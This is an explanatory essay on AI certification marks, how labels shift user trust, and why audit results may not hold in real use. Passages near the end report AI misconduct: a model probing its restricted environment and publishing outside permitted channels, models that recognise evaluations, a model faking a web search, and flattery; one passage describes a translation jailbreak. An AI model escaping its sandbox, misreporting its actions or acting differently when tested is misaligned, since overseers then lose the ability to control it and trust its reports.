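To measure reliance, researchers can have people answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) credits Schemmer and colleagues with a measure that has two parts:

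- Relative AI reliance covers the questions that the person first got wrong and the AI got right. It is the share of them on which she switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the questions that she first got right and the AI got wrong. It is the share of them on which she keeps her own answer.

Suppose a girl answers 100 maths questions and gets 60 right on her own, while an AI app gets 80 right. Both are right on 48 questions and wrong on 8. That leaves 32 questions where the app could correct her and 12 where it could mislead her. The table shows how a "Trusted AI" badge might change what she does.

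| | No badge | With the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the app's right answer | 16 of 32 (50%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Keeps her right answer when the app is wrong | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Right answers in the end, out of 100 | 73 | 78 |

The badge makes her more likely to accept the app's answers, whether they are right or wrong. She still gains five right answers overall, because the app makes fewer mistakes than she does. If the app got only 40 questions right and she reacted to the badge in the same way, the badge would lower her score from 59 right answers to 54, and she would get 60 by ignoring the app.

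If a badge makes a user 25 percentage points more likely to follow an app's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong, her accuracy changes by 0.25 times the gap between the app's accuracy and her own. If she is right 60% of the time, she gains 5 percentage points with an app that is right 80% of the time (0.25 × (80 − 60) = 5) and loses 5 with one that is right 40% of the time (0.25 × (40 − 60) = −5). So a badge that only makes people more willing to follow an AI helps those who do worse than the AI and hurts those who do better. Non-experts will often do worse than the AI, so relying on it more can improve their results.

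The number of bad apps that get the badge also matters. If badged apps are a mixture of these two, the girl gains on average when more than half of them are good. A girl who gets 75 right on her own gains on average only if more than seven in eight are good.

A badge that only raises a user's general confidence in an app can't make her both more likely to accept its correct answers and more likely to reject its wrong ones. To do both, the badge has to help her work out which answers to doubt. If an app scores 98% on algebra and 78% on geometry, a badge that covers only algebra might lead her to rely on the app for algebra and check its geometry answers.

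### What labels do to stated trust

After their interviews about the Digital Trust Label, Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people whose ages and genders matched the Swiss population. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). For each, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the label and rated both AIs again, this time assuming both had it.

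| Average rating, out of 100 | Before | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label had no criterion for accuracy, so none of this rise reflects evidence that the AI gives right answers. The clearest rise was in willingness to use the AI for hiring, which went from 36 to 64, though only 66 participants had picked that scenario. The size of the change is still striking, because the label's auditors don't check whether a hiring tool picks good candidates.

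Some of this added trust may be justified. The survey asked how much people would trust "the AI", which includes trusting it with their data, and someone worried about leaked medical records has good reason to be more willing to do that after learning that an auditor has checked the encryption. But 71% of respondents also said a label would make them more willing to accept an AI's decisions or recommendations, while 14% said it would not. That is harder to justify, because secure encryption is no reason to accept a diagnosis.

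The survey may also overstate the effect. The same people gave ratings before and after an explanation of the label, and many could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. For trust in high-stakes AI, the standard deviation of individual changes was 18 points, about twice the average rise, so some people's trust probably stayed the same or fell. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owned the label at the time, paid 2,500 francs towards the sample, though the researchers ran the study independently.

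Experiments that show the label to only some participants avoid the problem of repeated ratings. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where a fictional AI called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Some saw a label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw no label. All then rated MyJob from 1 to 7 on its competence ("MyJob is competent"), on its goodwill and integrity ("MyJob cares about my well-being") and on whether they intended to use systems like it.

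The second experiment added a fuller label listing the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group. The third used only the fuller label, on a sample chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half of that sample rated a music recommendation AI instead of MyJob.

| Experiment and label | People in the experiment | Rise in trust in competence | Rise in trust in goodwill and integrity | Rise in intention to use |
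|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plain label | 128 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2, plain label | 232 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2, label with requirements | 232 | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3, label with requirements | 846 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

All these rises are statistically significant, but their size is very uncertain. The same plain label on the same imaginary system had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although both recruited mostly young people living in Germany through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is the best guide to the general public. Trust in competence rose there by about 13% of the length of the scale, compared with 9% in the Swiss survey, so the repeated ratings probably don't explain most of the Swiss result.

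A higher rating for competence is partly reasonable, since the Commission's list includes technical robustness. A higher rating for goodwill is harder to justify, because an audit might establish that a company considered harm to applicants, but it can't establish that MyJob cares about anybody's well-being.

The fuller label raised trust in MyJob's competence by about half a point more than the plain one. But the extra information was a list of headings with no results, so participants learned what the certifier had looked at but not how well MyJob did. De Almeida and colleagues take the increase in trust as a reason to put more information on labels. It should also worry supporters of narrow marks a bit, because detail can apparently impress people even when it doesn't help them judge the system.

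The two research teams disagree about whether the stakes affect how much a mark raises ratings. Scharowski and colleagues saw larger rises for high-stakes AI, where ratings began lower and had more room to grow. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between AI that chooses job applicants and AI that chooses songs. They suggest that people may assume the certifier has already taken the greater risks into account. If so, when a certifier applies the same criteria to both products, people will give it too much credit for checking the hiring tool.

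### The system without the label

In the third experiment, each participant also rated a second fictional system, which never had a label and either handled university applications or recommended TV series. Participants who saw a label on their other system rated this one lower for competence than those who saw no labels (3.92 compared with 4.21). Their intention to use it was also lower (3.03 compared with 3.32). Trust in its goodwill and integrity didn't differ reliably between the groups.

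The drop of 0.3 points is small, but the gap between the two systems is much larger. Participants who saw one label trusted the labelled system's competence 1.15 points more than the other system's, while the gap for everyone else was 0.06 points. Neither group knew anything about how well the systems worked.

The unlabelled system did a different job, so it was not strictly a rival, and the researchers told participants that it had not received a label. The effect may be weaker in practice, because real products don't advertise the marks they lack. It could also be stronger when shoppers have to choose between direct rivals. Since few good AI products have a mark yet, any lost trust in unmarked ones would be mostly undeserved. A careful tutoring company that can't afford certification could lose customers to a worse one that can.

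### Seals that make no difference

Not every study finds that seals raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study whose plan was registered in advance, which makes it harder to search for a positive result afterwards. Seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in AI systems, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. These participants may be more trusting in general, so the issuer's reputation may not be the whole explanation.

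Who issued the label could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts had checked the system, which is close to what people want. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award such a label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. The Digital Trust Label belonged to a foundation at the time of that survey but now belongs to SGS, a company, so it might have less effect on the Swiss public today.

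If the issuer matters this much, a start-up's mark will probably cause little overtrust among people who have never heard of the start-up. It will also do little to help them choose. Both could change once the name becomes familiar, even if the audit does not improve.

Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues most wanted verification of the AI system, but verification seals were the type they understood least. This fits the general pattern that people want somebody to have checked but have a vague idea of what checking involves.

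A seal can also fail because people don't look at it. Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey (2012), in *Why Trust Seals Don't Work*, asked 60 experienced online shoppers to rate six websites, some with seals and some without, and tracked their eye movements. About 38% of the shoppers never looked at any of the seals. Those who noticed them rated the sites as more trustworthy, but many misunderstood what the seals meant, and some thought that a seal made any website legitimate. Participants in the AI experiments, by contrast, read an explanation of the label just before giving their ratings. If four in ten real users never notice a mark, its average effect will be a good deal smaller than in the AI experiments, though the people who do notice it may be just as misled.

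Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" on a certification mark may not help much either. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* compared the two words in descriptions of AI for cars and found no significant difference in how participants assigned accountability and blame in specific scenarios, or in how confident they felt about using the technology. Because it compared the words only with each other, it can't show whether either one leads to more trust than no such description would.

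### After people have used the system

Most of these participants never saw an AI do anything. In a CHI 2026 paper by Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues, 644 people worked online with an AI that identifies bacterial infestation. Some were told that the AI was certified, and it performed well for some participants and badly for others. The results below come from OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, apparently another machine-written summary, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

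Before using the AI, participants rated their trust in the certified version at 3.53 and in the uncertified version at 3.19. They were also slightly less vigilant about the certified version, at 3.67 compared with 3.87. The differences are modest, but they match critics' fear that people become less careful when they see a certificate.

Once participants had worked with the AI, its reliability became the strongest influence on both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. A poor performance from a certified AI violated people's expectations more than the same performance from an uncertified one, and this reduced their trust. Certifying a weak product may therefore hurt both the company and the certifier.

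The study also found that when the AI was unreliable, people who knew it was certified followed its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI presents this as a sign that certificates support appropriate reliance, but it gives no figure for how often participants kept their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. Without that second rate, it's unclear whether the certificate helped them. The girl with the bad tutoring app also accepts its right answers more often when it has a badge, but she ends up with fewer right answers because she accepts more of its wrong ones too.

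Experience can quickly displace a mark, which is reassuring, but only if people find out when the AI is wrong. A pupil who gets her homework back with the mistakes corrected will soon notice if her app is right only 80% of the time, not the 95% she expected, because the chance of 20 right answers in a row is then about 1%. Rare failures are much harder to learn from. If an app gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions, someone who asks 100 questions a month has a 90% chance of not seeing one that month. The rejected job applicant may never learn that the AI misjudged her.

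People don't always learn much even from regular feedback, as the simulated market for AI showed. Judging one system over many tasks is probably easier than keeping track of the ten systems in that market. Most people use a few AI products often and encounter others only once, through a bank or a hospital. A mark will probably have the most lasting influence on trust in the products people encounter only once.

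### From stated trust to behaviour

A rise in stated trust matters if people who trust an AI more also follow its advice more. Grawitch, in *The Judgment Problem Behind AI*, describes a study in which they did. Participants who thought the AI was trustworthy were more likely to consult it and adopt its recommendations, whether good or bad. The task made the advice hard to check, so participants had little else to go on. Grawitch concludes, much as in the tutoring example, that this tendency helps when people's trust in the AI matches its quality and otherwise leads to worse decisions.

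Together with the label experiments, this suggests that marks could lead to overreliance by raising people's belief in the AI, which then makes them follow its advice. But the evidence for these two steps comes from separate studies, and a belief formed over months of using AI may affect decisions more strongly than one formed by glancing at a logo.

In the simulated market, accuracy scores did not lead participants to delegate more, which is some evidence against the worry. But those scores gave participants accurate information about most of the systems, whereas the word "trustworthy" might encourage people to delegate without helping them choose.

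Studying labels on AI-generated images gave researchers a rare chance to compare what people believed with what was true. These labels are only a rough parallel to certification marks, because they just disclose where an image came from. Researchers from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, Ruhr University Bochum and a Max Planck Institute ran focus groups and then surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe, according to idw, a German science news service. CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from the conference, reports that the labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with AI-generated images, as intended. It also reports that people became less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made ones.

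Participants had apparently treated a label about a picture's origin as a guide to whether the claim beside it was true. A user who accepts a chatbot's medical advice because an auditor checked its data protection would be making a similar mistake. Warnings on some images also made the human-made ones look safer, much as endorsing one system in the experiment by de Almeida and colleagues made the unlabelled one look worse.

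### Imaginary systems have no error rate

MyJob does not exist, so it has no error rate, and nobody can say whether 4.27 or 5.06 is the right amount of trust in its competence. The same is true of the AIs in the Swiss survey and the imaginary fridges and voice assistants that Pfeuffer used to test traffic-light labels. These studies show fairly convincingly that a label can raise stated trust, but they can't show that people trust too much, because that would require comparing their trust with how well a system performs.

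Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people behave in imagined scenarios much as they do in real life. That may hold for choosing a music service, but it is harder to believe for medical diagnosis, where a real patient is frightened, may have a doctor in the room and can't quit as easily as a survey participant can. Intention to use is also an odd measure for a hiring tool, because the applicant doesn't decide whether the company uses MyJob. For her, overtrust would more likely mean accepting an unfair rejection without asking for a person to look at her application, and none of the experiments measured this.

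The measures of trust also have problems. In *To trust or distrust AI a questionnaire validation study*, Von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues (2025) tested the questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure trust in AI, which dates from 2000 and was not designed for AI. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate their trust. The answers did not fit the single scale its designers proposed, so a single trust score may combine different attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues instead asked one question, citing evidence that this detects changes in trust about as well as a longer questionnaire. But one question can't show whether people trust the AI's answers, its handling of their data or the company that runs it.

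In a better experiment, participants would work with a real AI system of known accuracy on questions with known answers, answering each question before and after seeing the AI's advice. Some would see no mark, some a mark for tested accuracy, and some a mark for data protection only. Researchers could then measure both reliance rates in every group, and repeat the test after a few weeks of use to see whether the effect lasts. The CHI 2026 study with 644 people comes closest to this design, since it varied both the certificate and the AI's reliability.

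The group shown the data-protection mark would be the most informative. If those participants switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones more often than people who saw no mark, they would be relying on the AI's answers because of a privacy audit. That would be overtrust by any definition, and it would be evidence against narrow marks as well as broad ones, unless the wording of the mark could prevent this effect.

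## Whether an audit result holds in everyday use

Whether a father trusts a tutoring app too much depends on how well it works for his daughter, but the auditors tested it only on their own questions. How well their result predicts the app's performance for her depends on how many questions they asked and how closely those questions resembled hers. Any mismatch between the two sets of questions weakens a promise of a stated level of performance in the user's own hands more than any other promise a mark can make.

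### What a clean run proves

A tutoring app that gives no abusive answers in 300 attempts could still give them almost 1% of the time. The same sum works for any kind of failure and any number of tests, provided the auditors pick their questions at random from those that pupils ask. If the app gives a dangerous answer to a share p of all questions, its chance of getting through n random ones without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors want the highest failure rate that would still give the app a 5% chance of a clean run:

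(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* says the Canadian statistician Hanley set it out in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* in 1983, and recommends it to surgeons in particular. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, says that a reader who meets the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

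If the app answers 100,000 questions a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 1,000 dangerous answers daily. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Daily failures this still allows at 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 570 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 140 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

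The second and third rows give the sizes of real test sets that Kaur (2026) examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The larger was the biggest of eight. Kaur argues that such sets are better than their critics think at detecting common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. A model that misbehaves once in 100 tries would pass all 520 tests only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model misbehaves less often than that. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tries would pass all 520 tests 95% of the time.

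To detect rare failures, Kaur looks to skilled testers who try to break the product. If a team caught nine in ten bad products and wrongly reported one in ten acceptable products as bad, an acceptable product would be nine times as likely as a bad one to pass. An ordinary test set would need about 4,400 questions to give equally strong evidence that a model misbehaves once in 2,000 tries rather than once in 1,000. Kaur made up the team's success rates as an illustration, and real test teams almost never publish theirs.

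A certifier also has to consider all its applicants together. If 100 apps with a 1% failure rate take the 300-question test, about five will pass by luck. If the maker of one of these apps can take the test ten times, with new questions each time and without fixing anything, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The 95% therefore holds only if the certifier counts every attempt.

It also assumes that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many versions of one question, and an app that handles one version will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The auditors' 300 tests then count as about 88 independent tests, and the ceiling rises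 from 1% to about 3.4%.

The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for any part of the product that got fewer tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule separately to age groups and to men and women. If only 60 of the 300 questions were about geometry, the run with no failures shows a failure rate below 5% for geometry.

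Auditors also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways, and the strictest definition covers only harmful answers. It excludes the gibberish that made up 6.1% of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly available model, and the 14.1% of cases in which Google's Gemma did not refuse a request but gave no harmful answer. A certifier that prints "no failures" without defining failure could mean any of the three.

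All these calculations concern failures the auditors know to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure that never came up in testing. They build on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a species she has not seen before. If 1,000 test sessions produce 12 kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is roughly 12 in 1,000. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so a company can keep testing until the limit is low enough and then stop.

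Their method and the rule of three both work only if the test sessions are drawn from the same mix of tasks as real use, or if the tester knows how the two differ. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking tests to use, a clean run puts no limit on failures in use, because every failure could occur in the part of real use that the tests didn't cover. Kaur compared two popular safety test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the test questions resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is partly deliberate, since the test writers were imitating attackers and most users are not attackers. But it means that passing those tests gives little evidence about how a chatbot will behave when someone uses it for homework.

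### A proof that stops at a stated size

Mathematical proof seems to offer a way out, because a proof does not depend on a sample. Researchers have such proofs for one weakness of image-recognition systems. An attacker can alter a picture too slightly for anyone to notice and make the system give a different answer. "Certified robustness" is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer for a particular picture. (The "certificate" here is a calculation, and no outside certifier takes part.)

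In the most flexible method, called randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and takes a vote. The result cannot change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading answers (with a safety margin for the limited number of votes), and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.64.

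That is a very small change. Each colour value in the picture runs from 0 to 1, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If somebody brightens each one by one step out of 255, nobody will see the difference, but the total change is about 1.5 and the proof no longer applies.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, add that such proofs are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted picture. The proofs also don't show that the answer is right. A system that gives the same answer to every picture, with 75% of the votes each time, would earn a certificate for all of them and be wrong about most. Cullen and colleagues worry that companies will hear "guaranteed" and drop their other protections. If engineers can misread a proof this way, a shopper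 who sees "certified robust" on a security camera is unlikely to guess that the guarantee concerns tiny changes to individual pixels.

### How everyday use departs from the tests

The people who use a product may be very different from the people who test it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters for chatbots that give medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home.

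When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, who did not use them. The chatbots alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

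The transcripts show why accuracy fell. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, often because the participant had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only partial information. Chatbots typically made about two suggestions, and participants then failed to pick the right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

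Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Some chatbots scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI systems playing patients, the simulated patients did much better than the real people, and their scores for naming conditions did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The participants were only pretending to be ill, and the chatbots date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher exam scores will lead to better results for users. Even so, a badge reading "names a relevant condition in 95% of cases" would have been accurate for the chatbots alone but nearly three times the rate their users achieved.

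Conversation length matters too. Many tests consist of a single question and a scored answer, while a lonely or anxious user may write hundreds of messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat transcripts from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed parts of these conversations, had current models write the next reply, and used another AI to score it. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the reply failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. That rose to 41.1% when the researchers included 350 earlier messages from the same conversation.

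These percentages don't measure behavior in ordinary chats, because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and the scoring AI was right only about 78% of the time when checked against human raters. But the AI scored the short and long versions the same way, so an auditor who used only the short ones would have reported too low a figure.

A chatbot can also become less reliable when a user disagrees with it over several messages. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions, presenting the options one after another, much as a patient might keep proposing new explanations for her symptoms. On each of three question sets, at least 14 of the 17 models did worse than when they saw all the options at once. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 percentage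 points on one set when the right answer was among the options. But when every option was wrong, as when a patient has the wrong idea about her illness, its rate of sticking to "none of the above" fell by 21 to 35 points, depending on the set.

The pattern appears in other groups of users. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in Japanese, and the median score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 after one further exchange and to 5.5 after another. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), an AI played a child aged 7 to 11 who kept asking follow-up questions. Answers often got worse as the conversation went on, even from models that did well on single questions. Results with real children could be better or worse, given how badly simulated patients predicted real ones.

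OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that after a set of updates, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company gave no starting rate, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. An auditor would need to know the actual rates before making any claim on a certification mark.

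A good result in one language may not hold in another. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It complied with fewer than 1% of them in English, but with 53% when the researchers used an online translator to put them into Zulu. That model is long outdated and its successors probably do better, but a certifier can only find out by testing in Zulu. By the rule of three, an app that supports 20 languages needs 300 tests without a failure in each, or 6,000 in all, to establish the 1% ceiling in every language.

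A model can also behave differently once a company connects it to tools or moves it to another setting. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, had the new model write a replacement and counted the bad ones. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Had the two matched, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even a company that tests its own model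 on its own users' conversations can get the forecast badly wrong because the test software differs from the live product.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. Staff told it to post a result only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Instead, the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its restricted environment, found one and published the result on a public website. Earlier models had stopped at that point. None of the company's tests before deployment had caught this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI paused internal access. It concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use". So if a chatbot passes an audit in a chat window, a customer still knows little about how it will behave once it can send emails from her account.

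Finally, the product can change after the audit without the user noticing. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, first in March 2023 and again in June. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, though the product's name stayed the same. Testing each update helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made a later model, GPT-4o, flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its tests before release had looked good because none of them measured flattery.

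Smaller changes happen all the time. When Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates typically varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between one model and the next. They can't say how much of this came from changes in what users asked and how much came from OpenAI adjusting the hidden instructions, which Brundage and colleagues would call configuration drift. Either way, a rate that an auditor measures in March may not hold in May.

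Some models also show signs of recognising tests. Williams and colleagues report that between 1.2% and 26.8% of GPT-5.2's samples from two groups of alignment tests included explicit reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software designed to detect the official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

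Most of the gap between official fuel figures and real driving arose without fraud. For decades, European regulators measured fuel consumption by running a car on laboratory rollers through a gentle, fixed pattern of speeds. Carmakers learned to prepare cars for this test, which did not include air conditioning, full-speed motorway driving or cold mornings. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with drivers' records and found that real consumption was less than 10% above the official figure in 2001 and about 40% above it by the mid-2010s. By then, a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres typically used about 7. The widening gap suggests that much of the official improvement in those years did not occur in real driving.

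EU regulators responded by phasing in a longer and faster laboratory test from September 2017. They also began to require emissions tests on public roads, with portable equipment fixed to the car. They accepted that road results would be worse, so they at first allowed new diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later cut this to about 1.5 times. Since 2021, new cars have also had to record their own fuel consumption, and the European Commission collects the data.

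The recorded data show that the gap has narrowed but not closed. The Commission reported in 2024 that petrol cars first registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel on the road than in the new test, and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official carbon dioxide figure, mainly because owners charged them far less often than the test assumed. An auditor of a medical chatbot makes the same kind of mistake by assuming that patients describe all their symptoms.

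American regulators, by contrast, have since the 1980s reduced the laboratory fuel-economy figure before printing it on the showroom label, at first by 10% for city driving and 22% for motorways. A certifier could similarly reduce a chatbot's test score, but only if somebody had measured the usual gap between tests and everyday use. Car regulators could measure it because every car burns a measurable amount of fuel. The gaps in the AI cases range from a few percentage points to a factor of 21 and depend on the model, the user and the software around it, so no single discount would be right for all of them.

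### What narrows the gap

Tests with real users address the problem that Bean and colleagues found, and the team recommends them before any chatbot gives medical advice to the public. Such tests need not be prohibitively expensive. At £2.25 each, the study's 1,298 participants cost about £3,000, although the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more. A certifier of the tutoring app could recruit 100 families, let the children bring their own homework and mark the answers they end up with. The certifier would still be predicting how the app would work for other children, but the prediction would rest on far fewer assumptions.

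For products already in use, replaying real conversations comes close to this and works on a much larger scale. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, their method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older type of test on the categories that both covered. For GPT-5.4, its predictions of exact rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

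Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. That accuracy is good enough to show which failures are common or rare, but too rough to support a claim like "fewer than one in 1,000" on a badge. Neither dataset would help much with the rarest failures, since something that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a sample of one million.

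Monitoring after release can catch some of the problems that remain after an audit. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be minor and then restored limited access. This worked because OpenAI's own staff were the users and could see what the model had done.

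Members of the public often can't report an AI product's mistakes because they don't know about them. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a mistake was made, and a pupil may not know that her answer was wrong. Drug regulators have a similar difficulty with side effects discovered after a medicine goes on sale. Their guidance warns against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, presumably because nobody knows how many patients never report anything. It tells companies to use the rule of three on the trial data. A certifier can likewise learn from complaints that an AI product has a problem, but not how common the problem is. To find that out, somebody has to check a random sample of ordinary uses, as car regulators now do with fuel records.

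When the product changes, the old result may no longer apply. The EU AI Act will require a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but it exempts changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. Auditors seem unlikely to repeat a full assessment very often. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify a system using a detailed list of questions from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. They chose a tiny model that reads viewers' facial expressions so that a film in an art installation can change with their emotions.

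The auditors did not get as far as a certificate. They examined two of the six areas in the catalogue. They thought the system could pass on reliability with better testing and documentation, but would need significant further work to pass on fairness because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how. The documents had gaps, the development team had moved on, and the lead developer, though helpful, could no longer supply some details. The catalogue was thorough but slow to work through. Some of its questions were near-duplicates, and it gave no guidance on how to answer its questions.

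Autischer and colleagues are researchers, not accredited auditors, and a company that wanted a certificate would have staff to fill the gaps. But they also observe that, for any applicant, the catalogue directs auditors to documents and never asks them to examine the code. If a company changes its system but not its documents, an auditor who repeats the assessment could pass it again without noticing the change. Autischer and colleagues say that systems retrained on new data need continuous monitoring and re-evaluation, which is difficult to combine with an assessment this laborious.

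A certifier can make this manageable by doing more extensive checks after larger changes. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every version of the tutoring app. Weekly updates with 300 new questions each time would mean 15,600 questions a year. The certifier can't add up the clean results from older versions to claim a lower failure rate, because the rule of three assumes that all the tests were run on the same product. A new underlying model, a connected tool, another language or a younger group of users would require a new trial with real people and another review of the documents. Until there is an agreed line between small and large changes, each certifier would have to publish its own.

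An expiry date limits the damage when a certifier misses a change. The right period depends on how often the product changes. A three-year term may suit a company's written procedures, but a three-year mark on an app that changes every week would cover about 150 versions.

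## Whether certifiers refuse and withdraw marks

An expiry date only helps if the certifier is willing to refuse renewal. If every applicant gets a mark and nobody loses one, a father who sees the badge on the tutoring app learns only that its maker filled in a form and paid.

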